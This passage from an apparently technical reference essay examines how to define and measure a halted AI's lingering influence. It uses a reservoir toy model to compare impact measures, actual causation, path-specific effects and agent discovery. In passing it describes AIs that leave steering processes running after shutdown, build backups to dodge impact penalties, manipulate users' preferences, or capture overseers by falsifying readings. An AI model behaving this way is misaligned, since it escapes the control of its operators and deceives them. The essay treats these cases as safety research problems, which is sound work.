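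Comparing probabilities also misses the device that swaps high and low water, because the device leaves the distribution of the water level unchanged. The comparison reveals the device only if rain is also among the variables, because the device makes high water coincide with dry weather.

The same paper also proposes defining low impact as being hard to detect. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in 19th-century London, that person's impact was probably very low. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal observer who receives randomly chosen data about the world at a later time, perhaps 50 years on. The smaller the share of the data this observer needs to tell, with a likelihood ratio of about ten, whether the AI was ever on, the larger the AI's impact. They measure the share of the data because an observer with all of it might always be able to tell.

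For a halted AI, one could set a threshold share and say that influence has ended once the observer needs more than that to detect it. But a statue of the AI would be easy to detect without steering anything, and a planner that steered events while imitating natural runoff would be hard to detect.

The remaining repair is to describe the world in coarser variables. Armstrong and Levinstein want these variables to be so numerous and varied that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. But Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument that large-scale variables are not enough. An AI might work out that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Killing all humans would be a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. The modeller therefore has to choose variables that people care about,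 but much of the appeal of impact measures was that nobody would have to specify human values in detail.

Coarse variables can also hide the effects that matter most. Suppose the only variable is whether the level reaches 3 and causes a flood. Without the AI, it never floods. With the surge or the timer, it floods whenever it rains, and with the controller or the planner, it never floods. The total effect on flooding is therefore zero for the controller and the planner, which respond to the rain, and nonzero for the surge and the timer, which ignore it.

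### Acting and then doing nothing

Researchers who design impact measures handle delayed effects with the two forward runs described earlier, which forecast what happens if the agent stops after its latest action and if it skips that action too. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proposed attainable utility preservation, compared the forecasts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after that time. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every later step, giving a difference k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and distant effects count for less. If the reservoir's AI opens the channel just before the halt, the forecasts differ by 1 once the water arrives, so the penalty for opening the channel covers an effect that comes after shutdown.

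The method is still closely related to the two versions of the definition. Let G_t be the level on some day after the halt if the agent follows its policy for its first t decisions and then does nothing. Decision t changes the level by G_t − G_{t−1}. If the agent made n decisions before the halt, its effects add up to

(G_1 − G_0) + (G_2 − G_1) + … + (G_n − G_{n−1}) = G_n − G_0,

provided that the random inputs are the same throughout. G_n is the actual level and G_0 is the level if the agent had never acted. So the step-by-step comparison divides the total effect among individual decisions, but the sum is the same total effect that never quite disappears. After the halt, there are no more decisions to add to it, so anyone who looks only at new entries will find zeros.

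In practice the penalties can't be negative, which causes problems when an agent undoes its own effects. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper has an example in which an agent must open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase and breaks it. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing from then on. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one.

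They therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the beginning. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The drawback is that the agent may also put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, as in the earlier example. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to determine which effects should stay. For example, designers could reward every state in which the vase is intact, not just the act of rescuing it.

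An AI that had to bring its total effect to zero before halting would face this problem on a larger scale. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes may do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If farmers have planted crops to suit the level the AI maintained, restoring the natural level could ruin their fields.

Krakovna and colleagues made these forecasts using a perfect model of their small grid worlds, but agents in real deployments don't have one. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models during evaluation. One of its examples is ToolEmu, a test in which a language model imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. Such a test could show that an agent tends to schedule jobs that keep running after it is shut down,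 but not what a particular job will do to a reservoir.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so their method wouldn't penalise it for spilling coffee inside the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that inaction is still the typical baseline in work on side effects. It also describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to measure an agent's performance against an agent that always delegates to a human. This baseline would be more realistic for a reservoir, since somebody else would have managed it if the AI hadn't. But then an AI that did exactly what a human operator would have done has no total effect on the water level, however much water it released.

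### When a backup would have done the same

The problem is clearest when the replacement is another AI. Suppose a standby AI releases the surge if the main AI doesn't. Let A = 1 if the main AI releases the water, and B = 1 if the standby AI does. Then

B = 1 − A, R = max(A, B), Y = W + R.

The main AI actually releases the water, so A = 1, B = 0 and R = 1. Under do(A = 0), the standby AI steps in, so B = 1 and R is still 1. The level doesn't depend on A, so the main AI has no total effect on it, even though it released the water. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with discovering this problem. Two AIs, each ready to take over from the other, can each conclude that it has almost no impact even though their combined impact is very large, and an AI might even build its own backup.

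Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others, though they call this a patch and not a principled solution. One way to do it is to judge each AI as if the other were off. This gives the right answer for the reservoir but the wrong one for AIs that work together, and Armstrong and Levinstein use that failure deliberately in another example. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. If either AI were off, the laser would miss regardless of the other's output, so each AI has a low impact by this standard even though together they deflect the asteroid.

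Work on actual causation, which asks what brought about a particular outcome in a particular case, has a better answer. According to Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- If the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other variables held fixed.
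- The event includes nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the other two conditions alone.

Most of the difficulty is deciding which variables may be held fixed, and at what values. Halpern and Pearl allow values that the variables didn't actually have, but also require that the original event would still produce the outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only the actual values, which makes that requirement unnecessary.

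For the reservoir, we hold B at its actual value of 0. Under do(A = 0, B = 0), no one releases any water, so the level is W instead of W + 1. The main AI's release is therefore an actual cause of the level and, if the rain was 2, the release is also an actual cause of the flood. The two definitions agree because B keeps its actual value. They also agree about the laser. Both AIs were actually on, so each stays on while we remove the other's coordinate. The laser misses in either case, so both AIs are causes.

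This only works if the model has the right variables. Suppose both AIs send a command to release the water, and the main AI's arrives first. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, nothing in it distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Similarly, the reservoir's operators would need a record of whose command opened the gate, not just of who sent one.

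If both commands arrive at the same moment and either would be enough, Halpern's version makes the pair the cause and each command only part of it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses this version to divide responsibility for accidents among AI agents. It first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then scores each remaining cause as 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. Two simultaneous commands each score 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. The main AI in the standby case also scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, because we had to hold B fixed. Without a standby AI it would score 1. Having a backup therefore halves the main AI's score, whereas it reduces the total effect to zero.

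Actual causation therefore captures the main AI's part in the surge, but it doesn't solve the problem of universal influence. Halpern proves that if an outcome would not have happened without some event, that event is a cause under every version of the definition. So the AI's breakfast is a cause of Alice's victory, and the twitch of a thumb is a cause of the exact position of a distant atom.

It also doesn't separate steered effects from effects in motion. In dry weather, the surge is a cause of the level being 1 and the planner is a cause of the level being 2. In wet weather, the planner adds no water and the level would have been 2 without it, so installing the planner isn't a cause of the level. In a similar example from Halpern, a bodyguard puts an antidote into someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it, and the antidote alone is not a cause of the person's survival.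 These verdicts reasonably describe what happened, but the one about the planner leaves out that it would have opened the valve if the rain had failed, which is relevant to whether the halted AI still controls the reservoir.

Even if a halted AI is an actual cause of one event, and that event is an actual cause of another, the AI may also not be an actual cause of the second. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so a second doctor doesn't treat him on Tuesday. One dose cures him and two would kill him. The Monday treatment is a cause of the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which is a cause of Billy being alive. But the Monday treatment isn't a cause of his being alive, because without it a single dose on Tuesday would have cured him.

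## Can influence be defined by the causal paths it takes?

The Monday treatment affects Billy both directly and through the second doctor's response. A total effect combines these two routes. A path-specific effect is the difference an intervention makes when its change travels only along selected paths.

This suggests that we could define a halted AI's influence as over once its decisions no longer make a difference through anything it left running, even if they still make a difference in other ways. The surge would then not count as influence, because it reaches the reservoir without passing through any device. This use of path-specific effects and the reservoir calculations below are this reference's own.

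### Sending a change down some paths and not others

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and by changing how many students attend. To isolate the effect through attendance, we work out how many students would attend if the lecture were online, then compute the test results with that attendance but with the lecture not online. This combination could never occur, but the model's functions still determine its result.

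Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the general case for a cause X, an outcome Y and a baseline value x* of the cause:

1. Select the arrows that make up the paths of interest.
2. In each variable's function, separate the inputs that arrive by selected arrows from the rest.
3. Let the selected inputs change when X changes from x* to x. Hold the other inputs at the values they would have under do(X = x*), with the same random inputs.
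4. Compute Y in this modified model and subtract the value Y has under do(X = x*).

For the reservoir, let L be what the AI left behind, with "nothing" as the baseline. L can affect the level Y through the channel water R or the valve V, but it does not affect the rain W. To find the effect through the valve, we select the arrows L → V and V → Y. The valve's function receives the actual L, but the level's function receives the baseline value of R, which is 0. The level in the modified model is therefore W + 0 + V. Subtracting the baseline level W gives V as the effect through the valve.

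| What the AI left | Through the channel | Through the valve, W = 0 | Through the valve, W = 2 | Through the valve, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A timer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fixed controller | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A planner | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The effect through the valve is 0 for the surge and averages 1 for each of the other three cases, whereas the total effect averaged 1 in all four. This separates the surge from the rest, but the timer, which ignores the weather, still has the same average as the planner.

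The individual cases differ because only the controller's and the planner's effects vary with the weather, but the definition gives no reason to treat a varying effect as a steered one. If half the surge evaporated in dry weather, its effect through the channel would be 1/2 when dry and 1 when wet, even though no process adjusts it. Selecting a path identifies where a change travelled but not whether it was steered, since a timer and a planner can send it through the same valve.

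Measuring effects along separate paths reveals influence that cancels out in the total effect. In the earlier example, the AI released a surge and left a pump to remove the extra water, so its total effect was zero. The effect was +1 through the channel and −1 through the pump. This example also shows why Pearl selects arrows rather than variables. To compute the −1, we must give the pump's function a surge of 1, so that there is water to remove, and the level's function a surge of 0. No single intervention on R could do both.

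The effects along separate paths don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose the AI left both a surge and a timer, the rain is 2, and the outcome is whether the level reaches 3 and causes a flood. Either the surge or the timer alone would cause a flood, so the effect along each path is 1. The total effect is also 1, because there is only one flood. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the effect along one path minus the effect of the reverse change along the other. Here the effect through the valve is 1. The reverse change removes the surge but keeps the timer, which still causes a flood, so its effect is 0 and the total is 1 − 0 = 1. In a linear model, such as the one for the level itself, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the effects along the paths add up to the total.

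### The baseline still matters

A path-specific effect uses the baseline twice, once as the alternative to the agent's decision and once to set all the inputs outside the selected paths. This can greatly affect the result, as in the standby example, where the main AI releases A, the standby releases B = 1 − A and the surge is R = max(A, B).

The effect along the direct path from A to R depends on the starting point. In the baseline, A = 0 and the standby is releasing water, so B = 1. Changing A to 1 while holding B at 1 leaves R at 1, so the effect is 0. Starting from what actually happened repeats the actual-causation calculation, in which changing A to 0 while holding B at 0 lowers R from 1 to 0, so the direct path accounts for the whole surge.

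A modeller could also choose a more realistic baseline than "nothing". If the operators would have opened the valve by 1 in any weather, the effect through the valve becomes V − 1. The timer then has no effect. The planner's effect is +1 in dry weather and −1 in wet weather, which averages to 0. The surge has an effect of −1 through the valve, because the AI that left it kept the valve shut. So under this baseline, the surge is the only leftover that has a lasting effect through the valve on average, and it is also the only one that involves no device.

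Holding an input at its baseline value also differs from fixing it at a value we choose. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at the patient's baseline of zero, the drug has no effect, so what Pearl calls its natural direct effect is zero. If we give the patient aspirin whether or not they get the drug, the drug works, and Pearl calls this its controlled direct effect. The natural effect is usually the relevant one for a halted AI, because we want to know how people would have behaved without the AI, not under conditions we impose.

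Some recent tools use the agent's own policy as the baseline. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) models a run of a language-model agent as a structural causal model. It resamples one step from that policy, runs the agent forward and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. This is a sensible way to find the step at which a run went wrong, but it would be a poor test of residual influence. An AI that installs a planner on every run would install it again after resampling, so the measured effect would be zero.

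### Removing the incentive but not the effect

Path-specific effects have already found a use in AI safety, mostly in training. Carey and colleagues use them to define a control incentive, which is a reason for an agent to influence a variable as a means to its goal. In the recommender example, D is the posts, O the user's opinion and U the number of clicks. Let O_d be the opinion the user would have after some other posts d. The agent has a control incentive on O if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

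E[U_{O_d}] ≠ E[U],

where U_{O_d} is the number of clicks with the actual posts but the other opinion. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. The recommender's diagram has the path D → O → U.

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing what the agent maximises. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. Their path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Designers compute it by giving the delicate variables baseline values and letting everything else respond to the action. The baseline values might come from a trusted policy, a rule for how the variables normally develop, or the current state. They must not depend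 on the agent's action, or the incentive would return.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016), a forerunner of this idea, formalises a suggestion by Chris Olah. In its example, an AI maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code that determines the signal, so it has no incentive to rewrite the code. A commenter on the post points out that an AI that ignores every effect through its shutdown button also ignores warning signs that matter only because they predict that the button will be pressed. It would therefore not use such a warning to limit the damage its shutdown might do.

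In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective, computed as if the person stays put, takes the long way. But if it has a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident, then deliberately takes the short way. Its average return rises from 1 to 1.43. The agent takes advantage of the accident without having set out to use the person, and its objective gives it no reason to pull the person out.

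Their larger experiment uses a content-recommendation simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks learn to recommend articles that users will click on. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every 10 steps, copies of the best systems replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they see nothing wrong with a platform earning loyalty through good service.

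The experiments ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and used three baselines for the preferences: their starting values, a slow drift towards each user's favourite type of article, and the values they would have under random recommendations. All three baselines reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the last reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

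But the preferences still drifted. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more drift because they show people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a path-specific objective removes the incentive to use a variable, but the agent may still affect the variable systematically as a side effect. The result is safe only if the variable is stable, which means that behaviour not aimed at changing it rarely does harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but doesn't break when used as a mallet.

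That limit is decisive for residual influence because the users of a halted recommender keep their changed preferences whether or not the system had an incentive to change them. The path-specific effect through preferences can be large even when the path-specific objective excluded it throughout training. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained with its method has a control incentive over the current step's state and rewards but none over later steps. At its last step before a shutdown, such an agent has no incentive to control anything that follows, but the effects of its action can still last for years.

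Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, had already raised the problem of side effects. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for a new player of a mobile game, aiming to get the player to buy expensive items. It can pick an opponent with an ordinary longsword or an equally skilled one with a flashy, costly sword that is no better. Losing to the flashy sword makes the player overrate it and buy it. If the AI instead predicts purchases from the player's original ranking of the items, then in its prediction the player learns only that swords are useful from either defeat, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the flashy one.

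This works as long as the ranking varies independently of whatever else the player learns from the match. Armstrong and Gorman warn that if the two are correlated, the agent can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the ranking. The researchers who developed the framework agreed that an agent may still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

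Koen Holtman gives an example of the method's effect in a comment on the same post. A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it comes to like pandas enough to click on the other four. The expected number of clicks is about 0.97 for cats and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for pandas, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. An agent that ignores the change in opinion uses a 40% chance for every panda post, which gives about 0.66 expected clicks, so it shows cats. Holtman therefore prefers to say that the method suppresses an incentive rather than removes it. The method can't prevent changes in opinion if every available post causes them.

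Cutting a causal path can also remove influence that agents need in order to learn. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) cuts the path from one agent's decision to another's while training them in two games. This made the first agent honest in a war game, but it made every policy optimal in the other game, so the agents learned nothing.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) penalises the preference shifts a recommender causes, regardless of why it causes them. The ideal baseline is how people's preferences would develop if they knew everything and fully controlled the process, but in practice the paper uses the preferences people would have under random recommendations. This approach is closer to what a test of residual influence needs, because it counts side effects. But it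 measures the total effect on preferences, so it can't distinguish a good recommendation from a manipulative one that shifted someone's tastes by the same amount.

Paths may do better at that. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses them to distinguish earning a human overseer's trust from capturing the overseer. An agent can benefit from what the overseer observes in both cases, so both satisfy the graphical test for a control incentive. But if the agent would still gain by controlling the observation after we cut the path from its conduct to that observation, it is capturing the overseer. Suppose the reservoir's AI convinced its operators that it had managed the water well, either through its record or by falsifying the gauge readings. The belief could last equally long after shutdown and lead to the same decisions in both cases, but it would have reached the operators by different paths.

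### What passes through other agents' responses

Much of an AI's influence after shutdown may pass through the people and programs that respond to what it did. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantity for this kind of influence, the part of an action's effect that passes through the later actions of selected other agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language-model agents work together, treats this quantity as a theoretical basis for identifying which agent caused a failure.

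The main example is the treatment of sepsis. An AI recommends a treatment, and a clinician either accepts it or replaces it with another. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient did badly, but would probably have done well if the AI had recommended E. Perhaps E is a better treatment, or perhaps the clinician would have reacted differently to E, in which case much of the credit belongs to the clinician.

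When the AI and the clinician each make only one decision, a path-specific effect can separate the two explanations. We let the clinician see E and respond, but compute the outcome as if the AI had recommended C. Any difference in the outcome must have come through the clinician.

Defining influence by its causal paths fails when there are several steps. Suppose a clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. The first treatment can influence this clinician only by changing the patient's condition. If we block the path from the treatment to the patient's condition, the path-specific effect through the clinician is always 0, even though a different treatment could have led the clinician to take over. If we leave that path open, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything, because it also includes the treatment's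 own effect on the patient.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by comparing three worlds:

- In the first, the AI recommends E and everything follows from that. We record what the clinician does.
- In the second, the AI recommends C, as it actually did. We record what the AI does afterwards.
- In the third, the AI recommends C and later acts as in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

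The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. In the third world, the clinician acts as they would for a patient who received E, while the treatment itself still affects the patient as C would. A path-specific effect compares only two worlds, so it cannot express this combination.

They tested the measure on simulated sepsis patients. They generated 100 failed treatments for each of several levels of trust, where more trust means the clinician overrides the AI less often. Then they looked for single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of their effect depended on how the clinician would have responded. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose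 and reached 0 when the clinician always followed the AI, but the path-specific version was still positive even then.

A second test used six simulated agents that try to spread out evenly as they move through a graph. The researchers knew the true causal model, so they could check their estimates for 854 selected actions. Small errors in the policies assumed for the agents had little effect on the estimates, but a wrong assumption about the random inputs could make them much worse. The test doesn't show how well such effects could be estimated outside a simulation.

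The sepsis problem remains after the AI has halted, because people respond to the changed world as well as to what an AI told them. Suppose the AI left a surge, and an operator who never heard from the AI watches the gauge. The operator opens a spillway that removes 1 if the level would otherwise reach 3. In wet weather, the level would be 2 without the surge, and the surge makes the operator open the spillway. If we select only a direct path from the AI to the operator, the effect is 0. For the agent-specific effect, we take the operator's response to the surge and apply it in the world without the surge. This lowers the level there from 2 to 1, so the effect is −1.

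### Dividing an effect between agents and states

A later paper from the same group, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), divides the total effect of an action into a part that passes through the later actions of all the agents and a part that passes through changes in the state of the world. This division looks very close to the distinction between steered effects and effects in motion.

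The two parts don't generally add up, for the same reason that separate paths didn't add up in the flood example. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore adapt Pearl's relation:

total effect = effect through the agents − reverse effect through the state.

To find the last term, we start from the world with the changed action, keep all the agents' responses to it, and undo its influence on the state. In the spillway example, the effect through the operator in wet weather was −1. For the reverse effect, we start with both the surge and the open spillway, where the level is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Removing the surge while the spillway stays open lowers the level to 1, a change of −1. The total is −1 − (−1) = 0, which is right because the level is 2 with or without the surge.

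One example applies the formula to a sepsis patient whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 45.6% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the remaining 54.4% comes from the patient's state.

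The part of the effect that passes through the agents can be divided among them. In the researchers' simulations, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. To make the shares add up, the researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents can be added. In the sepsis case, the AI's responses account for more of the effect than the clinician's own. If the clinician couldn't have predicted the AI's responses, the researchers suggest assigning the clinician only 73.5% of the blame.

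The state's part can also be divided among the later states, according to how much knowing each one would help predict that part. For the same patient, knowing the state at step 13 would remove almost all the uncertainty. This could help someone find where an effect became settled. But if nothing about the effect is uncertain, as in a case like the surge, the method has no uncertainty to divide and cannot pick out any state.

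### Does the division match steering?

Influence can be defined by its causal paths in the reservoir example, if the modeller chooses the right labels. Each column in the table below treats different devices as agents and everything else as part of the state. Each number is the average effect through the agents, and the effect through the state is 1 minus that number.

| What the AI left | Only the planner is an agent | The planner and the controller are agents | Every device is an agent |
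|---|---|---|---|
| A surge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A timer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A fixed controller | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column gives the result someone would want if only the planner steers. The last column repeats the effect through the valve. The water, the valve settings and the functions are the same in all three columns, and only the labels differ.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a list of agents, and their mathematics gives no way to decide what belongs on it. They give each agent a policy, which is the same kind of function as those that determine the state. An agent does not need to have a goal or adapt, so a timer that always opens the valve by 1 has a valid policy. This is harmless in a hospital, where everybody knows who the clinician is. But for a program that a halted AI left on a server, most of the problem is deciding whether it is an agent, and that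 requires a separate test.

Even with the right labels, dividing effects by causal path does not always separate the AI's steering from effects in motion. The surge is the clearest example of an effect in motion, yet in wet weather it has an effect of −1 through the operator with the spillway. In that case the operator is steering the level, and is working against what the AI left behind. Effects through agents therefore include resistance to the AI as well as work on its behalf. An operator who discovered the surge and repaired the damage would also add to these effects.

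The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent is steering but has nothing to do. In wet weather, the planner leaves the valve shut. The valve would also be shut in the baseline, so the effect through the planner is 0. If it rained every day for a month, the effect would be 0 every day, even though the planner would have opened the valve on the first dry day.

The method can also miss the influence of an agent that works through other agents. In another experiment, a language model instructed two actors that collected objects in a small grid world and delivered them for rewards. The researchers forced one actor to disobey by picking up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point instead of the pink one, and the other actor behaved as before. The method attributes all of the effect through the agents to the disobedient actor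 and none to the language model, even though the language model changed the plan. The language model can affect the world only through the actors' moves, and once those moves are fixed, its instructions make no further difference.

The researchers then changed the language model's instruction, telling the same actor to pick up the green object. The total effect stayed the same, but all of it now passed through the actor's responses and none through the state. Many AI systems would fit this pattern, because they act mainly by giving instructions to people and programs. If such a system halts after giving an instruction, its entire effect may pass through agents who carry on without it. This would be true whether an actor follows the instruction exactly or revises its plan whenever it meets an obstacle.

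## Is a process left running still steering, or only unfolding?

An actor that follows an instruction exactly and one that revises its plan at every obstacle behave identically until an obstacle appears. Finding out which kind a halted AI left behind requires changing something and observing the result. At the reservoir, the two obvious things to change are the rain and the valve's effect on the water, and these changes lead to different conclusions about the fixed controller. Applying these tests to leftover processes is original to this reference, as are the reservoir calculations.

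### Changing the rain

The response test asks whether a process left running changes its output when later conditions change. Everitt and colleagues supply most of what it needs. In their definition, a policy responds to a variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some individual case u for which

D_x(u) ≠ D(u),

which means that the intervention changes the decision D. One of their uses for this is fairness. A system that predicts students' grades can respond to race without any record of race, if race affects which high school a student attends and the system looks at the school.

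The definition is stated for an agent's decision, but it only requires a function for D, so we can replace D with the valve setting V and X with the rain W. The controller and the planner both set V to 2 under do(W = 0) and to 0 under do(W = 2). The timer sets V to 1 in both cases, and the AI that left only a surge left the valve shut. The valve setting therefore responds to rain under the controller and the planner, but not under the timer or after the surge. This test improves on the average effect through the valve, which was 1 for all three devices. It also detects the planner during a long rainy spell, when the planner's effect through the valve is 0.

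However, it matters which variable a process responds to. Suppose the rain stays the same and farmers pump 1 out of the reservoir. The fixed controller measures only the rain, so it leaves the valve alone and the level drops to 1. *Physical AI* (2026) defines feedback control as using measurements of a system's behaviour to adjust the inputs towards a target, and open-loop control as acting without measuring the controlled outcome. By that standard the reservoir's controller is open-loop, because it doesn't measure the level. A test of whether something is holding the level should therefore disturb the level in several ways.

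The bigger weakness is that almost everything responds to something. Suppose the AI left no controller, but a neglected wooden gate lets through 2 in dry weather and swells shut when it rains. Its function is V = 2 − W, the same as the controller's, so it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues give a similar example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow, but only by accident, and it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

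### Changing what the valve does

That observation about the rock is the basis of the adaptation test. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

To apply the test to the reservoir, we reverse the valve, so that a positive setting now drains water and a negative one adds it:

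Y = W + R − V.

Only the planner adapts. It works out a new rule, V = W − 2, which keeps the level at W − (W − 2) = 2, as before. The controller keeps setting V = 2 − W, so the level is now W − (2 − W) = 2W − 2, which is −2 in dry weather and 2 in wet weather. The timer keeps its setting of 1, so the level is −1 in dry weather and 1 in wet weather.

A feedback controller with a fixed rule does no better when the valve is reversed, even though it measures the level. Suppose it checks the level at regular intervals and each time adds half of whatever is missing. If the level starts 2 too low, the gap normally shrinks to 1 and then to 1/2. With the valve reversed, each correction removes that amount instead, and the gap grows from 2 to 3 and then to 4.5.

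In wet weather both rules give V = 0, before and after the reversal, so an operator who reversed the valve during a rainy week would see no difference between the planner and the controller. If the planner learns of the reversal only from results, the level will be −2 on the first dry day, and the planner will correct its rule afterwards. An operator who stopped watching after that first day would conclude that neither the planner nor the controller adapts.

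### How the discovery algorithm works

Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse makes a decision, D, to go left or right. Its final position, X, is the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

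If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. So it goes right. If q falls to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It also goes left if q stays at 0.9 and p falls to 0.25, because the ice will then probably carry it to the right.

The numbers p and q and the mouse's decision rule describe how events in the experiment depend on each other, and are not themselves events in any one run. Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable that describes such a dependence. The position's mechanism contains p, the utility's contains q, and the decision's contains the rule. Most causal models assume that mechanisms are independent of each other (the modularity assumption). Here, though, arrows run from the other two mechanisms to the mouse's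 rule, because changing the ice or the cheese changes the rule.

Putting the mouse in the left-hand square during one run intervenes on an ordinary variable and leaves the mouse's rule unchanged. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every run, so the mouse can learn about it, and the experimenter records the mouse's rule once it has settled.

An arrow into the rule doesn't yet show what the mouse is after, since the mouse adapts to the ice only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore pick out terminal edges. An arrow from one variable's mechanism to a decision's mechanism is terminal if it passes two checks:

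- The rule still responds to the mechanism when the variable no longer affects anything further downstream.
- The rule stops responding when the decision itself no longer affects anything.

The arrow from the utility's mechanism passes both checks. It passes the first because nothing lies downstream of U, and the second because a mouse whose choices had no effect would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. The arrow from the position's mechanism fails the first check, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up.

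The second check is useful for leftover machinery. Suppose silt halves the valve's flow and also jams the timer's gears, so that the timer opens the valve less far. The valve's effect and the timer's rule have both changed, which looks like adaptation. But the silt would jam the gears even if the valve's pipe led nowhere, so the arrow is not terminal.

The algorithm has two stages. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the first stage varies one while holding all variables outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow to the other if it changes. It then applies the two checks. The second stage labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm correctly labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance event.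 For the reservoir's planner, it labels V a decision and Y a utility. For the other three leftovers, it finds no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the true diagram under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses an optimal policy.
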